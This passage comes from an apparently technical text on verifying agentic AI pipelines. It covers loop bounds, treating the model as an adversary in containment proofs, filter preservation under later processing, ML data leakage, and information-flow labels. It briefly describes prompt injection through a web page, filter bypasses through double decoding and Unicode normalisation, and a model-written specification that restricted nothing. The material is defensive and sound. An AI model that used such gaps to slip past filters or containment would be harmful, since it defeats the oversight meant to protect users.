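The tool's rule language expresses the rule for deployments as "if a deployment occurs, an approval must follow". A workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies this rule. As the paper defines the automaton, a single deployment that is never approved leaves it in a waiting state, and only a second deployment moves it to the violation state. The language cannot refer to the past, so it cannot directly require approval before deployment. Anyone who uses such a tool should test each rule on a small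 workflow that ought to fail.

In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as bugs in how a workflow fits together. Only about a quarter of those bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. The others depended on how a stage behaves, such as whether it can start without one of its inputs or what happens when two stages write to the same place. This is a good reason to record outcomes and conditions as well as arrows.

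Their analyser also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, which the maintainers confirmed or fixed. One was a coverage failure in a workflow where a reviewer checked drafts but the software returned the final revision unreviewed. The help desk could easily end up with the same fault by letting the model rewrite a rejected reply and sending the last attempt unchecked.

### Loops without a limit

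Whether a loop must end is also a property of paths. In an incident that Chen and colleagues use as their running example, a research workflow sent every result from its verifying step back to its analysing step. A single run cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. The loop had no exit, so a search for groups of stages that can reach each other but cannot reach an end point would have found it.

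The help desk's loop of stages 3, 4 and 5 has exits, but the model decides when to take them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, argue that an exit the model controls does not limit how long a loop can run. Their example is a function in an open-source project called bisheng, which keeps calling the model for as long as it asks for more web searches. Each round adds to the message history, so each call costs more than the last. The code contains a `break` statement, but it exits only an inner loop.

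Their tool, IAL-Scan, works in four steps:

1. Extract the loops, model and tool calls, stored data and limits from Python code. Add the arrows that a framework creates without any visible call, such as a tool's result going back to the model.
2. Find groups of nodes that can all reach one another.
3. Keep the groups that a request can reach and in which the repeated work costs money or makes stored data grow.
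4. Determine what decides whether the loop continues, and whether some limit covers the whole of it.

The last step is the most important, because a program can contain a limit that does not stop the loop in question. If an inner agent may take at most ten turns, but an outer evaluator can restart it whenever it rejects the answer, the total number of turns has no limit. Chen and colleagues found two similar bugs. In one project, a failure counter reset to zero each time the software rewrapped the agent, so it never reached its cap. In another, no path led to the code that checked the number of steps.

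Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories. Its static analysis produced 340 candidates, of which manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects, and rejected 272 as false alarms. To reduce the manual review, the researchers had GPT-5.5 discard unlikely candidates, which left 74, including all 68 real ones. But in two repeat runs on the same candidates, the model kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68. A team that wants a guarantee therefore can't rely on a model to discard candidates. The static analysis doesn't provide complete coverage either, since it missed seven loops that other tools found.

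For the help desk, a counter in ordinary code is enough to limit the loop. It starts at zero for each customer message, goes up by one on the arrow from stage 5 to stage 3, and blocks that arrow once it reaches three. No stage inside the loop may reset it. The model then runs at most four times per message, and the original graph has 16 paths instead of an unlimited number.

### Letting the model return anything

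The hand analysis assumed that the model might ask for another document every time, without predicting what it would do. We can extend this assumption to the content of the model's requests by assuming that the model can return any permitted action, with any values, at any time. Verification researchers call this *havoc*.

Suppose the help desk's model can request a refund by giving an order number and an amount. Under the havoc assumption, it might give another customer's order number or an amount of a million dollars. The code around the model has to reject both. The model might also request $49 for every order in the database, and none of these requests would need a manager's approval, which is required only from $50. A rule about single refunds doesn't stop that, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

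A proof that treats the model as an adversary does not depend on the model's training or on what a customer has persuaded it to do. The proof still holds if the model is replaced, as long as the set of permitted actions stays the same. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) adopts this assumption for that reason, and calls it the strongest position available to a method that does not look inside the model. However, such a proof cannot establish anything that depends on the model behaving sensibly, such as that the customer eventually gets a useful answer.

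*Lean4Agent* (2026) makes the opposite choice. It gives each model step a precondition and a postcondition, and assumes that the step can achieve the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. If stage 5 should produce a reply that cites a document, and a later stage relies on the citation, the check passes even if no code looks for one. This is useful for checking whether a workflow makes sense when the model does its job. The assumption is wrong for a safety claim, which also has to cover the cases where the model fails to do its job.

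Engineers can also limit the actions available to the model, so that the proof has fewer cases to cover. In *GraphFlow* (2026), the model mostly picks an approved workflow and fills in its parameters. It can also propose limited edits, which must pass checks before anyone can use them.

### The PocketFlow proof

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. It represents the model as a method with no body, so the prover has to account for every value the method could return. PocketFlow's model can return four types of action. The policy lets the model read files only inside a given workspace and call only listed tools, and it limits the number of steps.

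The proof compares two descriptions of the system. One is a simple abstract machine that includes little beyond the policy. The other describes how the framework actually processes each action. The argument, called a *refinement* proof, goes as follows:

1. Prove that the abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. It is enough to show that the policy holds at the start and that no step can break it.
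2. Define when a state of the detailed machine matches a state of the abstract one, and show that their starting states match.
3. Show that whenever the two are in matching states and the detailed machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action and a corresponding effect, after which their states match again.
4. Show that if the abstract step obeys its policy, so does the detailed step.

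For any run of the detailed machine, steps 2 and 3 let us build an abstract run alongside it, one action at a time. For example, if the model asks to read a file outside the workspace, both machines take a step in which nothing happens. By step 1, the abstract run obeys the policy throughout, so by step 4 the detailed run does too. Dafny checked the proof and then translated the verified code into Python.

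A correct proof is worth little if the specification demands nothing. This was a real danger because Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs. As one precaution, the step that wrote the safety property could not see the implementation, so it could not simply describe what the code already did. Each specification also had to pass three tests:

- Dafny can read it and check its types within 30 seconds.
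- If the pipeline strips the key assumptions down to almost nothing and empties the proofs, verification fails. If it succeeded, the specification would not have required any proof.
- If a language model adds a plausible mistake to the proof file, verification fails.

All the specifications passed, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds per path, but one specification included a guarantee that restricted nothing. It came from a comparison in which the researchers gave the models access to the implementation while they wrote the property. One agent kept a list of the documents it had read, but the property template had only a list of tool calls. Because the two did not correspond, the model left the tool-call list empty in every state, so the property "every tool call in the list is a permitted one" was always true. Without access to the code, the model used the tool-call list to represent the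 documents, and the property did restrict what the list could contain. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a test that each part of the property applies to something in at least one reachable state.

A property as worded can also allow something it was meant to rule out. In the published proof, the workspace rule requires each path the agent reads to start with the workspace's root. If paths are plain text, `/workspace/../payroll.xlsx` starts with `/workspace` but leads outside it. The code would have to resolve the `..` before applying the rule.

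Above all, the guarantee assumes *effect exclusivity*, meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the modelled actions. If a permitted tool runs arbitrary shell commands, the proof still holds, but it establishes only that the agent used a permitted tool. The proof doesn't cover direct network access from the same process. Moon and Varshney also leave out concurrency and faults in Python, the operating system and the hardware, and recommend running the verified code inside a sandbox. The code that turns the model's raw text into an action is also unverified. For the help desk, this means listing every credential and network connection the assistant's process holds, because any of them could be a way around the refund check.

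### False alarms from connected branches

The havoc assumption is deliberately pessimistic about the model. The graph can also include paths that ordinary code never takes, so the analysis reports the path 1-2-4-5-7 even if the software switches streaming off after a timeout.

Keeping two facts at each stage removes this false alarm. One covers requests on which the input filter finished, and the other covers requests on which it timed out. Before stage 5, the first fact is "checked" and the second is "possibly unchecked". Requests on which the filter timed out can't take the streaming arrow, so it carries only the first fact to stage 7. Those requests must go through stage 6, which checks them, so both facts are "checked" at stage 7.

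A *path-sensitive* analysis records facts separately for different routes through a program. Each yes-or-no condition it tracks can double the number of facts at each stage, so for large programs researchers look for ways to separate only the routes where it helps.

Pathade and Khedker (2022), in *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses*, start from short stretches of a path that no run can follow from beginning to end. In the help desk, one such stretch runs from the timeout arrow 2→4 through stage 5 to the streaming arrow 5→7. Their method keeps the facts carried along the whole stretch separate from all others and discards them at its last arrow. On 30 programs, this took an average of 2.9 times as long as the ordinary analysis. It removed all the alarms about uninitialised variables in the best case and 18.5 per cent on average, but the geometric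 mean, which is less affected by a few large improvements, was only 3 per cent.

The method would not completely clear the help desk, because it only accepts stretches without loops. If the model asks for another document after a timeout, the request takes the arrow from stage 5 to stage 3 and leaves the stretch. When it comes back to stage 5, the analysis has lost the fact that the filter timed out, and the alarm returns. Keeping two facts per stage avoids this problem, because they stay separate all the way round the loop.

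*Efficient Path-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* (2021) describes another compromise, which tracks simple connections between conditions and uses them to discard impossible combinations early. About 70 per cent of the path conditions it built could occur, and a less precise analysis might report the other 30 per cent as problems. Agentproof treats every conditional arrow as possible, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

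A seven-stage pipeline is small enough to avoid most of these problems. The analyst can run the simple analysis first, look at each witness path, and separate the facts only where a real condition in the code rules the path out. That condition needs as much evidence as an arrow does. "Streaming is off after a timeout" is good enough if a line of code switches streaming off for that request, but not if it only describes current settings, which someone may change. "The model never requests another document after a timeout" can't remove an alarm, because the analysis treats that request as possible.

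## Checking that later stages do not undo the filter's work

Coverage doesn't guarantee that the filter would still accept a reply after a later stage changes it. In the text-message version of the help desk, stage 7 shortens every reply to 160 characters, so the analyst has to show that the filter would accept the shortened replies too.

### Preservation and filter invariance

Let *S* be the set of inputs the filter accepts. A later stage *t* satisfies *preservation* if *t*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that its output is in *S* whenever its input is. Inputs outside *S* don't matter because, by coverage, they never reach *t*.

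If several stages each preserve *S*, data that start in *S* stay there whatever order the stages run in and however often they repeat, even in a loop, so the analyst can check each stage separately. The fixed-point analysis tracks whether the filter would accept the data in their present form. A stage that preserves *S* leaves this fact unchanged, but a stage that may not preserve *S* changes it to "possibly unacceptable", and only another run of the filter can restore it.

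*Filter invariance* is the stronger condition that *F*(*t*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*. It implies preservation, because if the filter accepts *x*, it must also accept *t*(*x*), but preservation does not imply invariance. Suppose the filter rejects any text with a full card number in it, and a later stage replaces the middle digits of card numbers with asterisks. Accepted texts contain no card numbers, so the stage leaves them unchanged and preserves *S*. But the stage also turns rejected texts into acceptable ones, so the filter is not invariant under it. This is harmless as long as the filter runs first. Engineers need invariance to move the filter to the other side of a stage without changing which texts get through.

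Nobody can test the equation on every possible text, but there is a short proof when the filter reads only a *canonical form* of its input, a standard version that leaves out differences the filter is meant to ignore. Write *c*(*x*) for the canonical form and *G* for the filter's rule, so that *F*(*x*) = *G*(*c*(*x*)). If *t* leaves the canonical form unchanged, then

*F*(*t*(*x*)) = *G*(*c*(*t*(*x*))) = *G*(*c*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*).

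For example, a banned-word filter might first convert the text to lower case and reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space. A later stage that wraps long lines by turning some spaces into line breaks can't affect the filter's verdict. But if that stage also hyphenates words at the ends of lines, the canonical form changes and the proof no longer works.

Invariance doesn't show that the filter works. A filter that accepts everything is invariant under every stage, and a filter that ignores digits is invariant under a currency conversion that turns an approved 45 into 55. The canonical form has to keep everything that matters to the property.

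### What common stages preserve

Whether a stage preserves *S* depends on the filter's rule as well as on the stage. Suppose, for example, that the filter accepts texts that contain no banned word, and the software then truncates them only between words. Every word in the shortened text was also in the original, so the shortened text contains no banned word either. If "cat" is banned, a cut inside "category" can break the rule by leaving "cat". If the filter instead bans the letters c-a-t anywhere, even inside other words, the software can cut anywhere, since part of a text can't contain a string that the whole text lacks. Truncation is much less safe when the filter requires something to be present, because a cut at any point can remove a required notice such as "prices exclude tax".

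If two texts both contain the required notice, joining them preserves it, but joining can create a banned string that neither text had. For example, "abcd" contains "bc", but neither "ab" nor "cd" does. A separator between the texts prevents this if no banned string contains the separator, because any string that crossed the join would have to include it. Alternatively, the software can check only the last *k* − 1 characters of the first text and the first *k* − 1 of the second, where *k* is the length of the longest banned string. A filter that reads a streamed reply in pieces has the same problem and can solve it by keeping the last *k* − 1 characters it has read and checking them with the next piece. Joining can also break a length limit, since two texts of 100 characters each fit in a text message separately but not together.

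Decoding can turn harmless characters into forbidden ones. In web addresses, `%26` often stands for an ampersand, so a filter that forbids ampersands would accept `%26`, and a later decoding step would turn it into `&`. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order* describes the general mistake as validating input before converting it to canonical form, so that the software misses data that the conversion makes invalid. GCVE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public database of software weaknesses, recommends decoding before validating and making sure the software doesn't decode the same input twice. For example, `%2526` becomes `%26` after one decoding, passes the filter, and becomes `&` if a later stage decodes it again. The filter and the later stages should also use the same decoder, because two decoders can interpret damaged or ambiguous data differently.

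Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, often has several ways to write the same text. For example, "â" can be one character, or an "a" followed by a separate circumflex. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four forms, two of which also remove differences in formatting, for example by splitting the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i" and turning superscripts into ordinary digits. A filter that bans the digits 0 to 9 might therefore accept "m²", which later normalisation would turn into "m2". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these two forms blindly to arbitrary text, because they can remove distinctions that affect the meaning, as when 2⁵ becomes 25.

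None of the four forms changes ASCII text, which consists of unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. If an input guarantee limits order numbers to ASCII, normalising them is harmless whatever rule the filter uses. Any part of a normalised text is still normalised, but joining two normalised texts can give a text that isn't, as when one ends in "a" and the next starts with a separate circumflex. Software that normalises a streamed reply piece by piece can therefore deliver text that isn't normalised. Different versions of Unicode normalise the characters they share in the same way but can differ on newer ones, so the filter and the delivery code should use the same version.

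Templating puts variable text between fixed pieces, so it can cause the same problems as joining. It can also change the structure of the result. If a template puts the customer's name between single quotation marks, the apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends the field early. Escaping the apostrophe marks it as part of the name but makes the text longer. Filling in the finished text a second time can cause a problem similar to double decoding. If a customer's message contains `{order_number}`, the second pass replaces it with an actual order number that the filter never checked.

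Resizing an image replaces its pixels with new ones calculated from neighbouring pixels. If each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1, its value stays between the lowest and highest of the old values, and so within [0, 255]. Some methods use negative weights to get sharper edges, which can produce values outside that range unless the software clips them. For example, weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 applied to pixels with values 0, 255, 255 and 0 give about 287. Shrinking an image can also erase a thin line or make a printed notice unreadable, so a filter that examined the full-size image has not examined what the model receives.

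Most of these arguments fail if the filter is a learned classifier, because there is no written rule to reason from. A classifier might accept a reply but reject its first half, or accept two paragraphs separately but reject them together. The analyst should assume that any stage that changes what the classifier reads might not preserve *S*, unless there is a proof for that classifier and stage.

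### Tracking ranges and scales

Preprocessing for a model often has to deliver numbers in a certain range. Suppose an image model expects values in [−2, 2]. The pixels start in [0, 255], and the code divides them by 255, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25. An analysis with intervals applies each operation to the end points. Two faulty paths, one that skips the division by 255 and one that performs it twice, give different results:

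| Step | Correct path | Division skipped | Division done twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load pixels | [0, 255] | [0, 255] | [0, 255] |
| Divide by 255 | [0, 1] | [0, 255] | [0, 0.0039] |
| Subtract 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 254.5] | [−0.5, −0.4961] |
| Divide by 0.25 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 1018] | [−2, −1.984] |

The analysis joins the ranges from the correct path and the path without the division, which gives [−2, 1018]. This range breaks the model's contract, so the analysis reports a violation, even if the code only takes the faulty path for images from an old mobile app.

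The path that divides by 255 twice passes the check, because [−2, −1.984] lies inside [−2, 2] and the join with the correct path is still [−2, 2]. But every image on that path comes out almost uniformly dark. This mistake is easy to make because some image-loading functions already divide by 255, and a programmer who doesn't know that may do it again.

To catch it, the analysis must also track the scale. A small lattice is enough. Its facts are "raw", "unit" and "standardised", plus a top fact "unknown" that covers any mixture and a bottom fact for points that no path has reached. Dividing by 255 turns "raw" into "unit" and any other fact except bottom into "unknown". The subtraction and the division by 0.25 together turn "unit" into "standardised" and any other fact except bottom into "unknown". On the path that divides by 255 twice, the facts are "raw", "unit", "unknown" and "unknown",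 in that order. The model's input must be "standardised", so the analysis reports a violation.

An input can have the right range and scale and still be wrong for the model. The constants 0.5 and 0.25 might belong to another model, or the code might swap the image's height and width. To catch the second kind of error, *Ariadne* (Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues, 2018) proposed types that give each dimension a name as well as a size. In its example, a program loads images as rows of 784 numbers and reshapes each row into a 28 by 28 grid. A check on sizes can't tell the grid's rows from its columns, because there are 28 of each. If the programmer declares what the dimensions mean when loading the data, and which dimensions the next operation needs, an analysis can check whether the reshape is right.

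### Contracts for machine-learning code

Code often doesn't contain all the facts such an analysis needs. An analyser can detect that a script loads a file of insurance claims, but not whether 95 per cent of the claims have the same outcome. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) adds facts about the data to static analysis. Its tool, dille, looks for *silent semantic faults*, mistakes that can make a model worse without crashing the program. It covers Python scripts that train random forests, which are classifiers that take a majority vote of many decision trees.

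The tool works as follows:

1. Turn the script into a graph of the steps that load data, prepare them, train models and make predictions.
2. At each call to a library function, look up the *contracts* for that function. There are 46 contracts in all, and each states a condition on how a script may use the function.
3. If a contract concerns the data, follow the graph back to where the script loads the dataset, and get the relevant property from the data or from statistics that someone computed earlier.
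4. Work out how the later steps change that property, and check the contract against the result.

Step 4 uses what Meijer and colleagues call *API guarantees*, which serve as transfer functions. For example, a random forest's results are harder to interpret if two of its input columns are strongly correlated. The tool computes correlations for the original columns. The guarantee for a "drop column" step removes that column from the list, and the guarantee for splitting the data is that the correlations stay the same.

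One contract checks that training data and later data go through the same preparation, a property close to filter invariance. One insurance script used an encoder to turn the words in a column into numbers. It correctly fitted the encoder to the training data, but then fitted it again to the validation data. If one of the files contains no "No", the word "Yes" can become 1 in training and 0 in validation. The model then gets the opposite of what it learned, although every value is in range. At the prediction call, dille finds the matching training call, traces both preparation paths back and compares them step by step.

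The researchers tried the tool on 570 notebooks from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, whose datasets they could also obtain. It analysed 451 of them and reported 595 faults in 264 notebooks. But 435 of the faults were missing random seeds, which make a result hard to reproduce but needn't make the model worse. The other 160 faults were in 81 notebooks, or 18 per cent of those analysed. In a larger set of 5,563 notebooks, which the tool analysed without any data, the figure was 10 per cent.

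Two reviewers, one of whom had designed the analysis, checked a sample of 37 reported faults by hand. They could reach a verdict on 31 and found 29 of those correct, which is a precision of 94 per cent, although the paper gives 91. They checked at most five faults of each type, so neither figure describes the average report a user would see. For unequal preparation, the type most relevant to a deployed pipeline, only 60 per cent of the reports were correct. Meijer and colleagues did not measure how many faults the tool misses, so a clean result does not prove that a pipeline is free of faults.

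A company could let an outside analyst check its training code by sharing precomputed statistics and keeping the data private. With only these statistics, the tool still found 591 of the 595 faults, and 96 per cent of these analyses took less than a second. With no data at all, it found 486 faults, though most of those were missing seeds, and it found none of the 109 faults that depend on the data.

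### Leakage between training and test data

Earlier static analyses of machine-learning code looked for *data leakage*, in which information from the test data influences training. Developers estimate a classifier's accuracy by testing it on data they did not use to train it, and leakage can make that estimate too high. A learned filter's measured accuracy may be the main evidence that it works, so leakage can undermine that evidence before anyone builds the pipeline.

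Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with random data in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*. Their script generates 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers and randomly gives each row one of two labels, so no classifier should be more than about 50 per cent accurate. The script then uses all the rows to pick the 25 columns that best fit the labels, before splitting the rows into training and test data. The reported accuracy is 76 per cent.

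The analysis separates steps that treat each row on its own from steps that combine rows. Filling gaps with a fixed value keeps the rows independent, but scaling a column by its largest value doesn't, because one test row can then change every training row. In a sample of notebooks that the researchers also checked by hand, 40 of the tool's 41 reports were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 real problems. It reported leakage in 29.6 per cent of about 107,600 public notebooks on GitHub. In the notebooks the researchers tried to correct, the leakage often had little effect on accuracy.

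Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić (2022), in *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data Science Code*, developed another analysis in the same year. In a preprint from 2025, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, reported soundness problems in that work and gave a new analysis with a proof. For each table, it records which rows and columns of which files the table may depend on, and whether it is "untainted" or "maybe-tainted". The main rules are:

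- Loading a file gives all its rows, untainted.
- Selecting rows from an untainted table narrows the range of rows.
- Normalising or averaging makes the result maybe-tainted, because each value may now depend on every row.
- Combining two tables joins their facts. The result covers the sources of both and is maybe-tainted if either of them was.

The training and test data pass if their sources don't overlap and, where they come from the same file, neither is maybe-tainted. In one example, a script loads a file of credit applications, rescales two columns and then splits the rows. The two parts have no rows in common, but both are maybe-tainted, so the check fails. If the script split the rows first and rescaled each part separately, it would pass. But the preparation could still be wrong, because two separate rescalings can give the same original value two different numbers. Learning the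 scaling from the training data and applying it unchanged to the test data avoids both faults.

On 2,111 Kaggle notebooks, the analysis raised 25 correct alarms and two false ones. Fifteen of the correct alarms involved overlapping rows, which the earlier tool could not detect. In one notebook, the programmer had added 1 to the end of the training range, which put one row in both sets. The false alarms came from two library classes that use the same name for different functions, one that scales data and one that only encodes labels.

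The proof covers a small model language, and the implementation falls short of it. For example, it can't follow two names that refer to the same table. Notebooks also have unusually many paths because users can run their blocks of code, or cells, in any order, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that the wrong order can itself cause leakage. Urban and colleagues limited their tool to sequences of five cells, although the notebooks had 24 on average, so it could not find a leak that requires six. This limit may partly explain why the tool found problems in at most 16 notebooks, whereas Yang and colleagues reported leakage during preparation in over half of their Kaggle notebooks. The two studies also used different competitions and definitions, so neither rate is a good guide to how common leakage is elsewhere.

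### Data that change between check and use

Something outside the graph can also change the data. Suppose the filter at stage 6 accepts a reply and saves it in a database, and stage 7 reads it from there. If a member of staff edits the record in between, the customer gets the edited text. The graph shows an arrow straight from stage 6 to stage 7, so the analysis wrongly reports that the filter accepted the text the customer gets.

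Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. It can affect approvals too. If a manager approves a refund of $45 and the payment code then looks up the amount again, a change to the order in the meantime could make the payment $450. The same can happen inside a single program. A filter might approve a list of messages while another function still holds a reference to that list and can add a message after the check. Tests rarely catch such faults because the change has to happen in the short time between the check and the use.

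To find these problems, the analyst can ask where the software keeps each checked value before using it, and what else can write there. Every other writer needs its own arrow in the graph. If the analyst can't list all the writers, the safe choice is the havoc assumption, which says that reading the stored value can return anything. The fact after the read is then "possibly unacceptable".

Engineers can avoid the problem by making later stages use the same copy of the data that the filter checked. For a payment, the approval should contain the customer, the order and the amount, and the payment code should take all three from the approval instead of looking them up again. If the data has to go through shared storage, the filter can keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with different data. The next stage computes the hash again and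 stops if the two differ. The hash must be kept where nothing else that writes to the shared storage can change it. The owner of a web page can change it at any time, so the software should fetch the page once and give the filter and the model the same copy.

### Choosing a remedy

When a stage doesn't preserve *S*, the best fix is usually to move that stage in front of the filter. The help desk could shorten replies before stage 6, so that the filter examines exactly what the customer will read. This adds no extra check and needs no proof about the shortening. It only works if nothing after the filter changes the text again, and it isn't possible for changes made outside the company's software, such as when a phone network shortens messages.

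If the stage has to stay after the filter, the software can filter its output again. This works for any stage, including one that nobody understands well, but it adds delay and can reject more good replies. If each check wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good replies and the errors are independent, two checks reject about 2 per cent. The new check also needs the same coverage analysis as the old one, since it can time out or fail open too.

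Engineers can also pass later stages an *immutable* value, which the program can't change after creating it, and give it a type that records the check. In the help desk, only stage 6 would be able to create an `AcceptedReply`, and the delivery function would accept nothing else. If someone later adds a shortcut from the model to delivery, the type checker rejects the code because the model returns ordinary text. Shortening an `AcceptedReply` also produces ordinary text, which has to go through the filter again. The type checker therefore checks both coverage and preservation every time someone changes the program.

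The guarantee depends on the language and the surrounding code. Python doesn't enforce type annotations when a program runs, and code can bypass most attempts to make a value unchangeable. The team therefore has to run a separate type checker and forbid code that creates an `AcceptedReply` outside the filter. A value also loses its type when it is stored in a database or sent over a network, so the receiving program needs a hash or a digital signature to confirm that the filter accepted the reply. The type should also identify the filter and its version, because the current filter may reject a reply that an older one accepted.

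When the company can't control a later change, engineers can make the filter stricter, so that it accepts only a smaller set *S*′ of inputs for which *t*(*S*′) ⊆ *S*. For example, if a phone network may cut messages after 160 characters, the filter could require the full safety warning to appear within the first 160.

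## Following untrusted and private data through model calls

Flow properties depend on where a text came from, so a filter that checks only its content can't verify them. An invoice can pass every content check and still come from a fraudster, and a polite summary can reveal facts from someone's private calendar. To check flow properties, the software attaches a *label* to each piece of data, recording how trusted or private it is, and works out the label of everything computed from it.

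### Denning's lattice

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning arranged such labels in a lattice. Data may flow to a place only if their label is at or below the highest label the place accepts. Data computed from several sources get the join of the sources' labels. An analysis can therefore track these labels with the same joins and fixed points it uses for "checked" and "possibly unchecked".

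For an AI agent, two scales are enough to start with. On the trust scale, trusted ⊑ untrusted, and on the privacy scale, public ⊑ private. Together they give four labels:

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | the user's instruction | the user's calendar |
| Untrusted | a web page | a stranger's email to the user |

One label is at or below another if it is no higher on either scale. Trusted public is the lowest label and untrusted private is the highest. Untrusted public and trusted private can't be compared, because a web page is less trusted than a calendar but also less private. Their join is untrusted private.

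Real systems often use larger lattices. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a document's privacy label is the set of people who may read it. Joining two labels keeps only the people in both, so if a text draws on one document for Ann and Bob and another for Bob and Carol, only Bob may read it.

### A lunch invitation

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange lunch with someone outside the company. The agent reads the user's calendar and a restaurant's web page, then writes an email. The model call has three inputs, and its output gets their join:

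(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

The software labels the model's output with the join of all the labels in the prompt because no written rule shows which inputs the model used. This is as pessimistic as the earlier assumption that the model can return any permitted action.

Each action has a highest label that it accepts. Showing the draft to the user can accept all four labels, since the calendar is the user's own. Emailing an outsider accepts only trusted public data, so the software blocks the email. Either private or untrusted data alone would be enough to block it. The draft might mention a medical appointment from the calendar, or the web page might contain a hidden instruction to send the guest a fraudulent link. Planting instructions in data that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*.

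The software has to check the label that the action would produce, which can be higher than the current label. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The agent has read nothing private before the call, so a check of its current label would allow the email.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In an *explicit flow*, a program copies data or computes something from them. In an *implicit flow*, the data affect which action the program takes. The following program never copies the bank balance into the email, but the email still reveals something about it:

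```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a leak of this kind, which researchers have known about since the 1970s. Suppose the balance is private, and a monitor raises a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it. If the balance is above 1,000, the program sets `tmp` to False. That assignment depends on private data, so `tmp` becomes private. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` stays True and public, and the email goes out. Otherwise, `tmp` stays True and public, `rich` becomes False but stays public, and no email goes out. An outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is above 1,000, even though `rich` is labelled public in both runs.

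The monitor misses the leak because it follows only one run, and the leak depends on an assignment that this run skipped. A static analysis examines both branches. It marks `tmp` as private because one branch assigns to it under a private condition, marks `rich` as private because it depends on `tmp`, and reports the email. A monitor can instead stop the program whenever it tries to change a public variable under a private condition. Here it would stop at the third line if the balance is above 1,000. This prevents the email, but anyone who notices that the program stopped still learns one bit about the balance.

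### Noninterference

*Noninterference* means that changing inputs an observer isn't allowed to see never changes what the observer sees. For privacy, two runs that differ only in private data have the same public outputs. The property also applies to trust, where two runs that differ only in untrusted data have the same trusted outputs. The help desk's rule that a retrieved document must not change the reply address is an example of this second use.

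Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two runs with identical inputs can have different outputs. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the outputs. They also allow for runs that stop early or never finish, as in this example:

| What an outsider sees | Calendar shows a free day | Calendar shows a busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent | 50% | 40% |
| No email | 30% | 50% |
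| Run never finishes | 20% | 10% |

The definition takes the larger probability for each finished outcome and requires the total to be at most 100 per cent. Here the larger probability is 50 per cent for both outcomes, so the example just passes. The unfinished runs could account for the whole difference between the columns, because both would be 50–50 if those runs had all finished with the right outcomes. If every run finished, the two columns would have to be identical to pass.

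Garby and colleagues also prove that the leak, measured as the *statistical distance* between the columns, can never exceed the average chance that a run fails to finish. The statistical distance is half the sum of the differences in the finished outcomes. Here it is half the sum of 10 and 20, or 15 per cent, which equals the limit. The definition therefore guarantees little about a program that its monitor stops half the time.

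### Endorsement

Strict labels rule out many useful tasks. Suppose an agent sorts incoming emails into "billing", "delivery", "returns" and "other", and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The category depends on a stranger's email, so it is untrusted, and a tool that accepts only trusted text would not send the reply.

*Endorsement* means deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted. It's fairly safe here if ordinary code first confirms that the value is one of the four categories. The sender of a malicious email can still cause the wrong category to be chosen, but can't put their own sentence in the subject line. With *n* possible values, the sender controls at most log₂ *n* bits, which is two bits for four categories. The corresponding step for privacy, relabelling private data as public, is *declassification*.

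The damage an endorsed value can do depends on the actions that use it, not on how many bits it contains. If the value is "approve" or "reject" and the next stage pays a refund, one bit is enough for fraud. An analyst should therefore list every endorsement together with the actions that depend on it.

### What to check before a run and during it

An agent usually picks its next tool after reading the result of the last one, and it may write new code as it runs. Labels can also change, for example when someone shares a document with a colleague. A check done entirely in advance would have to assume that each conversation contains everything the agent could read. If the agent has access to email and the web, every conversation would be labeled untrusted and private from the start, and the check would reject every email to an outsider. Most systems therefore update labels at run time and check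 them before each action.

The analyst can still establish several things in advance:

- Every tool call goes through the code that checks labels. This is a coverage property, so the node-removal test applies.
- Every data source has a label, and every action has a limit.
- Only listed endorsement and declassification steps can lower a label.
- The fixed parts of the pipeline satisfy their flow rules. If stage 7 of the help desk takes the reply address from the customer's login, the address is trusted on every path, whatever stage 3 retrieves. If the model writes the address, it is untrusted on every path that includes a retrieved document.

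### CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS

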